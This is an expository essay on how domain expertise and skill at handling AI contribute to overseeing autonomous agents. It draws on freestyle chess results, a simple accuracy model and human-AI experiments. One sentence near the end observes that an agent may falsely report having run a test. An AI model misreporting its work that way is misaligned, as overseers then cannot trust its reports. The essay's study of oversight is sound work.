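# Process skill and domain expertise in the oversight of AI agents

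## What overseeing an AI agent requires, and the two kinds of skill

Overseeing an AI agent means directing a system that carries out tasks by itself, checking what it produces, and stopping or correcting it when it goes wrong. People bring both knowledge of the field the agent works in and skill in handling the AI itself. Which contributes more is an open question, and the answer affects whom a hospital or a software company should put in charge of its agents. The question predates today's agents. In 2005, two amateurs won an online chess tournament that allowed computer help, ahead of teams that included grandmasters, and commentators credited their skill in running the chess programs. Most research since then has studied people who take advice from an AI system or work alongside one, and far less has studied people supervising an agent that acts alone.

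### Agents and their overseers

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. When asked about a faulty program, a chatbot returns an explanation, while an agent opens the files, edits them, runs the tests, and edits again if the tests fail. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent similarly, as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents.

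An agent can do a lot of work between instructions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Each instruction led to around ten actions on average. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do it, so the person overseeing the agent is responsible for many choices they didn't make.

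The overseer is the person responsible for directing an AI system, checking its work, and stopping or correcting it. For an agent, the overseer is usually the user. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes someone who pursues their own goal while also granting permissions, checking accuracy and trying to foresee what each step might lead to.

An overseer sets the task, watches the work, judges the result and intervenes where necessary. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for everything after the task is set, drawing on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. In this framework, the overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides whether to act, intervenes, and then monitors again to see what the intervention did. For example, a radiologist notices a false alarm from a diagnostic tool, judges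 that it could harm the patient, overrides it and changes the report.

The oversight loop can fail at several points. Gaube and colleagues argue that monitoring succeeds only if the relevant cue is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. To intervene, the overseer needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the action must still be feasible. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong folder while tidying a company's records. The log may omit the deletion, or the overseer may miss the entry or mistake it for routine cleaning. An overseer who understands what happened may not know how to restore the folder, or the backup may already have expired.

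Agents make oversight harder. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents generate intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them, and that constant permission requests lead to "approval fatigue", where users stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet the more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to stepping in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, though the figures do not measure whether the interruptions came at the right moments. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which requires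 some knowledge of the work.

### Two skills that are hard to pull apart

Domain expertise is knowledge and practised judgement in the field of the work, such as medicine or programming. Process skill is the ability to work well with AI in any field: framing requests, questioning, steering, cross-checking, and knowing when to rely on the output. Cross-checking means checking an output against a second source, such as another model, a test or a document. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), overseers are typically either domain experts who can judge the accuracy of an output or people trained to detect AI failures.

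Suppose two people each have an agent prepare a tax return. One is a tax accountant with twenty years in practice who has never used an agent, and the other is an office manager who uses agents every day but knows no tax law. The accountant immediately sees that one deduction does not apply, but gave the agent only one vague sentence of instruction and believes its report that it checked every receipt. The office manager asks for the source of every figure and has a second model check the return. The second model gives a different answer about the deduction, and the office manager cannot tell which answer is right.

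The two kinds of skill are seldom separate in real people, because a data scientist who uses agents at work practises both at once. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 professionals about their years of experience in each of seven areas of data science, their confidence, how often they did such work without AI and how often they did it with AI. The 28 answers were so consistent (Cronbach's alpha was 0.97, out of a maximum of 1) that the researchers merged them into one expertise score. Alpha was high partly because there were so many questions, and the average correlation between two answers was 0.56. The combined score cannot separate an expert's knowledge of data science from their practice in using AI for it.

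Anthropic's study of expertise has a similar problem, because its measure of domain expertise can also reflect process skill. A model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at the task in hand. An accountant who had never used Python, but who told the agent exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce, would count as an expert. The model based its ratings on how precisely users framed their directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and who corrected whom, all of which are also signs of process skill. Sessions with a novice rating reached verified success, meaning success with hard evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. Anthropic attributes the difference to domain expertise, but some of it may well come from skill at directing the agent.

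Years of experience are a poor guide to either skill. *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015), a review, concludes that beyond the first several years, differences between individuals probably matter more than differences in experience. *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience* (2023), which recorded programmers' brain activity and eye movements, likewise found that years of experience predicted their performance little or not at all. Time spent with AI doesn't guarantee good habits in checking it, either.

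Asking people how good they are with AI reveals little about their skill. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, pooled three studies and found almost no correlation (about 0.06) between people's ratings of their own AI literacy and their scores on a test of it, though all three studies came from one research programme. Verí also found no validated test of the full set of abilities needed to supervise an agent, such as limiting its permissions, returning to a known-good state after a mistake, and distinguishing an agent's claim to have finished from evidence that it has.

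### A model of what the overseer adds

Some simple arithmetic shows how the two skills work together. Let a be the chance that the AI's output is right, and r the chance that the overseer keeps a right output. Let d be the chance that the overseer notices a wrong output, and f the chance of repairing it once noticed. The final result is right if the AI was right and the overseer left the output alone, or if the AI was wrong and the overseer both caught the error and fixed it:

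final accuracy = a·r + (1 − a)·d·f

Without an overseer, accuracy would simply be a. Oversight therefore helps only if the overseer repairs more wrong outputs than they spoil right ones:

(1 − a)·d·f > a·(1 − r)

Process skill mostly raises d, and domain expertise mostly raises f. These links are not strict, since an expert may spot a wrong figure without deliberately checking, and a skilled user of AI can sometimes repair an error by making the agent redo the work. Both skills should help an overseer leave correct outputs unchanged. The figures in this table are invented.

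| Overseer | r | d | f | Accuracy if the AI is right 90% of the time | Accuracy if the AI is right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who checks little | 0.98 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.909 | 0.973 |
| Careful non-expert | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.879 | 0.943 |
| Careful non-expert who refers errors to an expert | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.909 | 0.946 |
| Overseer with both skills | 0.98 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.945 | 0.977 |

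When an AI is right 90% of the time, an expert who checks little adds less than one percentage point of accuracy, because they miss seven errors in ten. A careful non-expert notices twice as many errors but still does worse than the AI alone, because they spoil 4.5 right outputs in every hundred and repair only 2.4 wrong ones. If the non-expert instead refers suspected errors to an expert, accuracy rises to 0.909, and the expert sees about one output in ten, including the false alarms. That figure is probably an underestimate, because the expert would recognise some of the false alarms. If the expert cleared them all, accuracy would be 0.954, higher than with a single overseer who has both skills.

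Because d and f multiply, an increase in one helps more when the other is higher. Raising d from 0.3 to 0.7 adds 3.6 points for a person who can repair 90% of the errors they notice, but only 1.6 points for a person who can repair 40%.

With an AI that is right 99% of the time, every overseer in the table lowers accuracy. Out of a hundred outputs, the expert who checks little corrects about 0.3 and spoils about 2. To raise accuracy, that expert would have to keep more than 99.7% of right outputs. Overseeing very accurate systems can still be worthwhile, because some errors do more harm than others. The same expert does more good than harm if an error that slips through does more than about seven times the damage of a spoiled right output.

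The model leaves out two things that matter especially for agents. It takes *a* as given, but an agent's overseer usually writes the instructions, and better instructions raise *a* before any checking begins. It also treats the work as a single output, but an agent takes many steps, and one of them can be harmful even when the result looks right.

### Accepting too much and accepting too little

Automation bias means giving an AI's advice more weight than it deserves, and automation neglect means giving it less. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls the resulting behaviours over-reliance, which is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. In the model, automation bias lowers d and automation neglect lowers r.

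Automation bias has received more attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and identifies people's preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to stay aware of this bias. In interviews and other preliminary work with 12 AI users, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users often didn't notice lapses in their oversight of agents. Automation bias may also get worse over time through deskilling, in which people lose their own ability by relying on automation.

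Warning overseers to be more suspicious is an incomplete remedy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses a distinction from signal detection theory, the study of how observers pick out a signal from noise. Sensitivity is how well an overseer can tell flawed work from sound work. The criterion is how much evidence of a problem the overseer needs before rejecting the work. Becoming more suspicious only lowers the criterion, so the overseer rejects more flawed work but also more sound work. An overseer with greater sensitivity can reject more flawed work without rejecting more sound work, or accept more sound work without accepting more flawed work.

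An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) illustrates the trade-off. The AI's advice was right 75% of the time. In one condition, participants kept 68% of the right advice and successfully overrode 44% of the wrong advice. In another, they kept 77% and overrode 35%. The conditions changed how often people followed the AI but had little effect on how well they could tell good advice from bad. The model gives accuracies of about 0.62 and 0.67 for these figures, both lower than the 0.75 participants would have achieved by accepting all the advice.

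### Assisted performance and gain from AI

Assisted performance is how well a person does with AI. Gain from AI is assisted performance minus the same person's performance alone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a specialist gets 80% of cases right alone and 88% with AI, while a generalist gets 65% right alone and 80% with AI. The specialist has the better assisted performance, but the generalist gains more (15 points versus 8). If both had gained 8 points, specialist knowledge would still predict assisted performance but not gain.

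An employer choosing an overseer cares mainly about the quality of the final work, so assisted performance is the more useful measure. Gain matters more when deciding who should receive an AI tool. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* and found that none of years of experience, subspecialty or familiarity with AI tools reliably predicted gain. Because this finding concerns gain rather than assisted performance, it does not show that a novice would oversee the AI as well as a specialist.

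People who do better with AI than without it may still do no better than the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis of 1,955 comparisons, found that people with AI outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

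Gain is also easy to mismeasure. People who happen to do badly on the cases they read alone tend to look as if AI helped them a lot, because they would probably have done better on other cases even without it. When Yu and colleagues calculated unassisted skill and gain from the same cases, weaker radiologists appeared to benefit much more from AI. When they used separate cases for each calculation, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

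## Freestyle chess: amateurs, grandmasters and their computers

In freestyle chess, players may use any help during a game, including chess programs (engines), databases and other people. A centaur is a human who works with an engine. Freestyle chess is useful for comparing process skill with domain expertise because chess ratings measure domain expertise unusually well. A player's Elo rating summarises past results in one number, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to take about 76% of the game points.

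The idea came from Garry Kasparov, who became world champion in 1985. In 1998 he played a six-game match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in which each player could consult a computer. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess, but with computers they drew 3–3. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) explained that the machine had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. Six games are weak evidence, but they suggest that an AI can narrow the gap between a great expert and a very good one.

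### How two amateurs won in 2005

The first PAL/CSS freestyle tournament took place online in May and June 2005, with a first prize of $10,000. Each side had an hour per game plus 15 seconds per move. Untitled players had to get through a qualifier, which drew 48 entrants. The chess software company and news site ChessBase reported in *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) that an unknown team named ZackS won the qualifier with 6 points out of 7 and the main event with 6.5 out of 8, finishing a full point ahead each time. Two entries running Hydra, a chess supercomputer with 16 or 32 processors, failed to reach the quarter-finals. ZackS then beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov 2.5–1.5 in the final, although Dobrov had help from a colleague rated above 2600, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005).

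ZackS was Steven Cramton, a school soccer coach, and Zackary Stephen, a database administrator with a master's degree in statistics. Their account, *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth*, published by ChessBase in 2005, lists their US ratings as 1685 and 1381 (the first news report listed Stephen's as 1398). In the semi-final they knocked out a grandmaster rated 2542. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1685 should score less than one point in a hundred unaided games against such an opponent.

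They used three ordinary personal computers, one of which belonged to Cramton's father, and mostly ran two commercial engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. For each move, they first picked candidates, usually three or fewer, from their own experience of similar positions or from what the engines agreed on. Each of them then explored different lines. When one found a strong continuation, they looked at it together and compared the engines' evaluations.

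Cross-checking like this is easier in chess than in most work. When two engines disagree, a player can follow each line several moves further and see which one leads to the better position. The office manager in the earlier example had no comparable way to test two conflicting answers about a tax deduction.

Cramton and Stephen listed several strengths, including their knowledge of how each engine evaluated particular types of position. Stephen had built this knowledge by playing more than 10,000 engine games on the tournament's server. They also said they could get past the "horizon effect", in which an engine of that time calculated to a limited depth and could misjudge a position whose consequences lay beyond it. The other strengths they listed were their use of databases, their criteria for selecting moves, and extensive opening preparation.

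Opening preparation is a form of chess knowledge, and it mattered a lot in the final. In the third game, Stephen's team switched to an opening he had tested in hundreds of engine games. Their sixteenth move was one he had found months earlier in a correspondence game, and they reached it with more time on the clock than they had started with. Later they rejected a pawn move that almost every engine ranked first and chose a queen move, because it would force Dobrov to misplace his own queen before he could advance his central pawns. They won the game, but that doesn't prove the queen move was better.

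The two winners were weak players by tournament standards, but they knew a good deal about chess. An Elo rating measures how well someone plays unaided against the clock. It reflects little of a player's skill at patient research into openings, which a 1400-rated player with engines and a database can do very well. The ZackS win is good evidence that a team could succeed without strong unaided play, but much weaker evidence about whether a team could succeed without chess knowledge.

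### What one tournament can prove

Kasparov concluded from the result that a "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, a strong human with a machine and an inferior process. He attributed the amateurs' win to their skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into positions.

Nobody observed the process that Kasparov called inferior. ChessBase noted during the event that most of the quarter-finalists were reluctant to describe their systems or methods. Kasparov inferred from the grandmasters' loss that they had worked less well with their computers. They may have, but weaker openings or bad luck could also have made them lose.

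Before the final, the tournament seemed to support the opposite conclusion. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers, and ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) called a grandmaster with a computer the most powerful chess-playing entity on the planet. That inference was also weak, because titled players could have taken most of the quarter-final places simply by making up most of the field. Only about eleven of the 43 entrants in the main event had come through the qualifier, and the rest were titled players and leading computer teams.

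*Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) gives ratings for freestyle play based on 2,445 games. ZackS, the winner of the first tournament, ranked 33rd among the 118 entrants with at least 15 games, with a rating of 2616 from 65 games. The team of Vasik Rajlich, an international master (the title below grandmaster) who had written the engine Rybka, ranked second, with 2740 from 62 games. A rough calculation from the numbers of games and draws puts the uncertainty in that 124-point gap at about 40 points, so luck probably doesn't account for all of it. ZackS was a good team, but a team with both chess expertise and deep knowledge of its engine did better over the longer run. Rajlich may also have had better software, since he wrote it.

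Individual tournaments remained hard to predict. No team won the title twice until Rajlich's did at the sixth event. ChessBase reported that no previous champion reached the final of the eighth, in 2008.

### Chess skill and engine skill in 112 players

*Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) provides a better test because it uses a much larger set of games. It followed 112 players through three kinds of official tournament between 2000 and 2017. In conventional chess, the players had no help. In centaur chess, they could consult an engine at any time. In engine chess, the engine played the whole game, and the human only chose the engine, tuned its settings and prepared its databases.

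The researchers estimated how a player's chess rating affected the chance of winning or losing, controlling for the opponent's rating, the colour of the pieces, the time limits and other factors. They also gave each player a separate rating for play with engines, based on earlier results in centaur or engine tournaments. The effects below are percentage-point changes in the chance of winning or losing for a player whose chess or engine-play rating is one standard deviation higher than another's.

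| | Conventional chess | Centaur chess | Engine chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in the main analysis | 4,929 | 905 | 122 |
| Share of games drawn | 39% | 54% | 77% |
| Effect of a higher chess rating | 22 points more likely to win, 16 less likely to lose | No detectable effect on wins, slightly fewer losses | No detectable effect |
| Effect of a higher rating for play with engines | – | 7.6 points more likely to win | 8.4 points less likely to lose |

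Chess rating strongly predicted players' results when they played unaided but barely did so once they had engines. The same people played in all three formats, so this contrast can't come from comparing different groups of players. The engines' own ratings didn't predict results either, presumably because nearly everyone could get a top engine free or for about $60.

Chess skill may have mattered more in centaur games than the study concludes. Each extra rating point cut the risk of losing by about 0.01 percentage points, which Krakowski and colleagues call negligible, but a difference of one standard deviation (183 rating points) cut it by roughly two percentage points. The estimate was nearly twice as large in an analysis of 499 games that also accounted for the engines' ratings. An effect of two to four percentage points is far smaller than the 16 points in conventional chess, but it isn't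 trivial compared with the 7.6 points for skill with engines.

The 7.6-point figure needs checking because the rating behind it comes from past results. Past winners of centaur games tend to win again, which shows that they have some lasting advantage but not what it is. It could be skill at questioning engines, a private collection of openings or a faster computer. The researchers therefore tried a measure that doesn't depend on results, the number of different engines a player had used in earlier tournaments. Players who had used more engines lost fewer centaur games. This supports the idea of a distinct skill, although the rating predicted more wins and the engine count predicted fewer losses. Adding the number of games played to the analysis made little difference, so experience of the format alone is an unlikely explanation.

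Self-selection is a second concern, but strong chess players did not avoid centaur chess at the start. In 2005 the average rating was 2,462 in centaur tournaments and 2,487 in conventional ones. The strong players left later, and by 2014 the centaur average had fallen to 1,928. Krakowski and colleagues repeated the analysis on the years 2005–2008, before most of that decline, and found the same pattern. But every player in the sample belonged to FIDE, the international chess federation, so the study compares better and worse chess players and does not include people who never learned the game.

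The study also reports that skill with engines is unrelated to chess skill in centaur games, and perhaps negatively related to it in engine games. This result comes from comparing each player with himself or herself at other times, to see whether the player's results with engines rose or fell as their chess rating changed. It does not show whether grandmasters make better centaurs than club players.

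Krakowski and colleagues found background information on 12 of the 20 people who had won centaur or engine tournaments. Ten of the 12 had studied computer science, data science or software engineering and worked in one of those fields. Only six had an official chess rating, and their average was 1,994, just below the US federation's "expert" level. They give no such breakdown for the losers, so most entrants may have had computing backgrounds too.

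The strength of the engines is the biggest limit on applying the chess results elsewhere. The engines had an average rating of 3,155, while the players averaged a little over 1,800. The two scales are only broadly comparable, but with a gap of more than 1,300 points, a player who uses general chess knowledge to overrule the engine will usually make the move worse, whether that player is rated 1,700 or 2,000. A second engine can also supply a good replacement for a doubtful move, so correcting an error takes little chess skill. Under those conditions, differences in human expertise can make little difference to the result. They should matter more where experts know things that the AI doesn't, and Krakowski and colleagues expect traditional expertise to keep some of its value in fields where AI replaces only part of what experts do.

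Of the three formats, engine chess most resembles supervising an autonomous agent, because the human sets the system up and then lets it work, but it also has the weakest evidence. Of the 122 games, 77% were drawn, leaving only about 28 with a winner, and the researchers fitted a model with many control variables to this data. When they limited the sample to the 74 games with known engine ratings, the effect of skill with engines was no longer statistically significant.

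### Humans with engines against engines alone

Comparing one centaur with another can't show whether the human improved on the machine. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (Regan, 2013) addressed that question by measuring move quality. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, took 850 performances from the PAL/CSS tournaments, each with at least 100 moves, and 849 by engines playing alone in the same years, 2005–2008. He analysed them all with a newer engine, Stockfish 4, and ranked them on three measures. The first was how often the player chose Stockfish's preferred move. The second was the average error per move, meaning how much worse Stockfish rated the chosen move than the best one. The third scaled that error to allow for people and engines both making larger errors when one side is well ahead.

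Freestyle teams took 8 of the top 10 places on matching moves, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. The two groups were the same size, so an even split would have given each half the places. Freestyle teams took slightly less than half on raw error and scaled error.

The two error measures probably deserve more weight than the rate of matching an engine's moves, because a team that plays whatever several engines agree on will tend to match another engine too, even when an alternative was just as good. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the freestyle teams, though, because they had between 60 and 90 minutes for the whole game plus a few seconds per move. The engine performances that did best on error came from a series of matches in which each side had two hours for its first 40 moves. Regan also had to guard against a bias in his earlier study, which had used a version of Rybka to judge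 the moves when many freestyle teams had played with Rybka. The results are consistent with a modest human contribution that an engine could roughly match with more thinking time.

Nickel's report on the sixth tournament shows what that contribution could be. One finalist, Mission Control, was a 32-processor machine running Rybka without human help, and it had won the preliminary event outright. In the first round of the final it met the team of Nick Carlin, an English IT specialist. Carlin's team steered the game into a sharp opening and played a new move that took the engine out of its stored openings. The engine kept replying quickly when the position required a longer search. Three moves later, Carlin's team prepared an attack that depended on a sacrifice beyond the engine's search depth. By the time the engine could detect it, the game was lost. The team had to know where this kind of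 engine was weak and understand chess well enough to find a position that exposed the weakness. Mission Control still finished sixth of ten, ahead of several human-assisted teams.

### Knowing when to overrule a stronger partner

Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, built a simulation to study how a weaker player can tell when a stronger one is wrong. Their team consisted of two neural networks. Maia had learned from human games to play like a strong amateur, at a rating of about 1900, while Leela had learned only by playing against itself. When the two recommended different moves, a third program, the manager, chose between them. The team played 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish, and its score was the share of points won.

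In the first experiment the two members were about equally strong. Alone, Maia scored 0.40 and Leela 0.35. The researchers then compared three managers:

- An expert manager, another version of Stockfish, judged both moves on their merits. The team scored 0.48 with a shallow-searching expert and at best 0.50 with deeper search. At its deepest setting, the same expert would have scored 0.94 playing for itself.
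- A trained manager never saw the recommended moves. It had learned from the outcomes of earlier games which member to trust in which kind of position. The team scored 0.54.
- An "oracle" could simulate both members and the opponent, which no real manager could do. The team scored 0.80.

Extra expertise in the manager therefore soon stopped helping, and knowing the team members was worth slightly more. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that this is due to a "curse of knowledge": the expert rates each move as if it were going to play the rest of the game itself, although Maia and Leela will. It gives high ratings to moves that need precise follow-up, which the weaker players then fail to provide. Someone overseeing an AI agent could make the same mistake by approving a plan that they could carry out but the agent can't.

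Domain knowledge still played some part. The researchers found that the trained manager paid more attention to pieces than to empty squares, and more to pieces under attack than to safe ones, although nobody had taught it the rules. It had picked up some chess while learning whom to trust. Shoresh and Loewenstein conclude that a human centaur with no knowledge of chess would probably fail.

The advantage of knowing one's partner also shrank as the gap in strength between the partners grew. When Leela was moderately stronger than Maia, both managers still improved on Leela alone, but the expert did better than the trained manager. With larger gaps, neither manager helped. The oracle still found large gains, so Maia's moves could improve the team's play, but only in a few important positions that the realistic managers couldn't identify.

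No humans took part in these experiments, and the trained manager had unusually good feedback. For every disagreement in its training games, the researchers played out both recommendations and recorded the results. Stephen got similar feedback from his thousands of engine games. People who supervise agents at work seldom find out how the other choice would have turned out, so they will probably learn an agent's weaknesses much more slowly.

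### When the engines hardly err

Correspondence chess shows how the human contribution changed as engines improved. Players have days to think about each move and the international federation allows them to use engines, so human research has its best chance of making a difference there. Jon Edwards wrote *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) after winning the 32nd world championship. He finished with two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from a clerical error, whereas Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with 12 more wins than losses.

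Edwards could still point to games from a few years earlier in which he had out-researched both his opponent and the engines. In one, the engines recommended a line that won a pawn but led to an endgame that the other side could easily hold. Edwards had prepared a different move well before the game began. It led to a winning endgame that was too far ahead for the engines to evaluate correctly. Such discoveries became very rare after engines based on neural networks arrived. Edwards thought the main hope left was slow manoeuvring in blocked positions. He tried this in the world final and spent 37 moves inducing a single pawn advance. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which allows a draw under the rules, so he had to change plans, and the game was drawn.

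The final of the following championship ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and 10 wins, and all 10 wins came about because one player died suddenly, according to *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025). Ten people shared the title. In *Not all draws are the same*, Nickel (2025) put the share of draws at around 98% in many correspondence tournaments. In November 2025 the federation's server hosted a strong tournament to test a scoring system that separates better draws from worse ones.

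Part of this is specific to chess, which is probably a draw with good play, so a player might improve slightly on the engine's moves without winning more games. But the players in these events are among the world's most skilled and patient users of engines, and they can hardly gain an advantage over one another. Skill with engines remained a source of wins for longer than unaided playing strength did, but it too has lost most of its value. Even an excellent cross-checker has almost no errors left to find, as in the earlier model when the AI is right 99% of the time.

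The chess record covers only part of what overseers of agents do. The rules of chess fix the goal, and an engine can only propose legal moves. An agent can complete a task flawlessly and still have misunderstood what its user wanted, or it can damage something outside the task. If agents become as reliable at their work as engines are at chess, checking the quality of each step will add little, and an overseer's skill will matter mainly for setting the goal, limiting what the agent can access or change, and catching the rare error that would do serious harm.

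## Experiments that measure skill with AI separately from skill alone

In chess, players' ratings for unaided play barely predicted how well they played with an engine. To learn whether this holds elsewhere, researchers have to test the same people alone and with AI. Most experiments compare only group averages, which can show whether AI helps people but not whether some people are better at working with it.

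### When people with AI outperform both

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons, mostly with systems that predated generative AI. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. *AutoAnalysis*, the same team's 2026 update, found a similar pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies.

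The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were stronger at the task. Where people alone outperformed the AI alone, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. A likely reason is that people who are better than the AI at a task can also recognise the AI's mistakes, which would favour domain expertise. But this compares different experiments, and tasks on which people beat the AI may differ in other ways too.

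*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) examined seven medical studies and found that experts working with AI outperformed both the experts alone and the AI alone in only three. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the unaided experts, but the experts corrected too few of its errors, which means d·f in the earlier model was too low.

These averages provide little information about process skill. The 2024 analysis found no significant difference between types of participant, while the 2026 update found that crowdworkers, people recruited online for small paid tasks, gained less from AI than other participants. Crowdworkers may differ from professionals in motivation and assigned tasks as well as expertise. Participants also had little opportunity to become skilled. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025)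 re-examined the experiments in the 2024 analysis and found that most gave people no feedback on outcomes.

### Two ability scores for each person

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, set out to measure each person's skill with AI separately from their skill alone. They used data on 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, some alone and some while chatting with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. According to Northeastern University's *Want to get better at using AI?*, people alone got about 56% of the answers right, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. After adjusting for the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the users, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points and Llama by 23. Llama therefore helped almost as much as GPT-4o, even though it did worse alone than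 people did.

The estimates come from item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of questions together. A person who happened to get hard questions then doesn't look less able than one who got easy questions. A stripped-down model of this type, with two abilities per person, has two lines:

alone: P(correct) = σ(θᵢ − bⱼ)

with AI: P(correct) = σ(κᵢ + gₘ − bⱼ)

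Here θᵢ is person i's ability when working alone, κᵢ is the same person's ability when working with AI, bⱼ is the difficulty of question j, and gₘ is the help that everyone gets from AI model m. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. For example, σ(0) is 50% and σ(1) is about 73%.

Suppose a question has difficulty 1 and the AI gives everyone a boost of 1. Ana has θ = 2 and κ = 1, while Ben has θ = 1 and κ = 1.5. Alone, Ana has a 73% chance of answering correctly and Ben has a 50% chance. With AI, Ana stays at 73% and Ben rises to 82%. If there were only one ability, κ would equal θ for everyone. Ana would then have an 88% chance with AI and Ben 73%, and using AI could not change anyone's ranking. The statistical question is whether real people's rankings change often enough to justify the second score.

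*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) revisits the results and finds that skill with AI is distinct from skill alone. Treating the two abilities as distinct improved the model's predictive score by 50.9 log units (standard error 10.2), which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The improvement per answer is small, though. If each of the 667 people gave ten answers, the better model would assign, on average, less than 1% more probability to the answer a person gave. Single answers are noisy, so even an important trait might not improve these predictions much.

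Ability with AI can be statistically distinct from solo ability and still be closely related to it. With enough data, a model could separate two abilities that have a correlation of 0.9. Riedl and Weidmann also found that people with high solo ability performed best overall, even though people with lower solo ability gained more from AI. Solo ability therefore remained a good guide to assisted performance, unlike in centaur chess, where the engines were far stronger than all the players.

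### Reasoning about what the partner knows

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone else knows, believes or wants. Riedl and Weidmann found that people with more of it did better when working with AI but not when working alone. This makes it unlikely that the trait is just general ability, but verbal fluency or willingness to type long messages could also help only when working with AI.

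Northeastern University's article describes some participants who opened with "Help me answer this question" without including the question, and others who told the AI that they were bad at maths and asked for an explanation suitable for a 12-year-old. According to Riedl, people who consider what the AI knows write better prompts, which produce better answers. Riedl and Weidmann also found that the quality of the AI's responses varied with moment-to-moment changes in the same person's perspective-taking. Fixed differences between people, such as intelligence or education, can't explain that variation.

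The variation from moment to moment also weakens the case for a fixed trait, because it may partly reflect attention or effort. Someone who forgets to paste in the question may be poor at imagining the AI's point of view, or may just be in a hurry.

Riedl and Rosas report that people with a theory-of-mind score of zero got no benefit from AI. The estimate was −0.07, with an interval from −0.84 to 0.70. That range includes both serious harm and a large benefit, so the data can't show whether theory of mind is necessary to benefit from AI.

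Riedl concludes that "There's no special AI skill", only the social skills that also help people work with each other. If so, process skill would apply across fields and to work with people as well as AI. But the result covers only one part of process skill, explaining a problem to a chatbot. In the earlier model, theory of mind may therefore raise *a* (the AI's accuracy) much more than *d* (the chance of noticing an error). An agent can understand a request perfectly and still falsely report that it ran a test.

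### Knowing how good you are

Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, studied a different trait, calibration, which is how closely a person's confidence matches their accuracy. A perfectly calibrated person is correct in about 70% of the judgements they make with 70% confidence.

The experiment asked 732 people to judge the likelihood that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. The researchers randomly chose some participants to see an AI's estimate for some of the photographs. The AI was more accurate than the average participant but less accurate than the best, and participants knew this. An answer of 80% counted as "over 21" with 80% confidence, and an answer of 30% counted as "not over 21" with 70% confidence. Ability was the share of right classifications without AI, and calibration was

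calibration = −|average confidence − average accuracy|

so that zero is the best possible score. Someone who is right 65% of the time but 85% confident scores −0.20. The researchers measured both traits on different photographs from those they used to measure the effect of AI, which avoids the false pattern that Yu and colleagues found when they used the same cases for both.

People with low ability gained more from AI, and among people of equal ability, those who were better calibrated gained more. People who knew that their ability was low gained the most. Caplin and colleagues estimate that AI would reduce inequality in performance by nearly twice as much as it does now if people were not miscalibrated.

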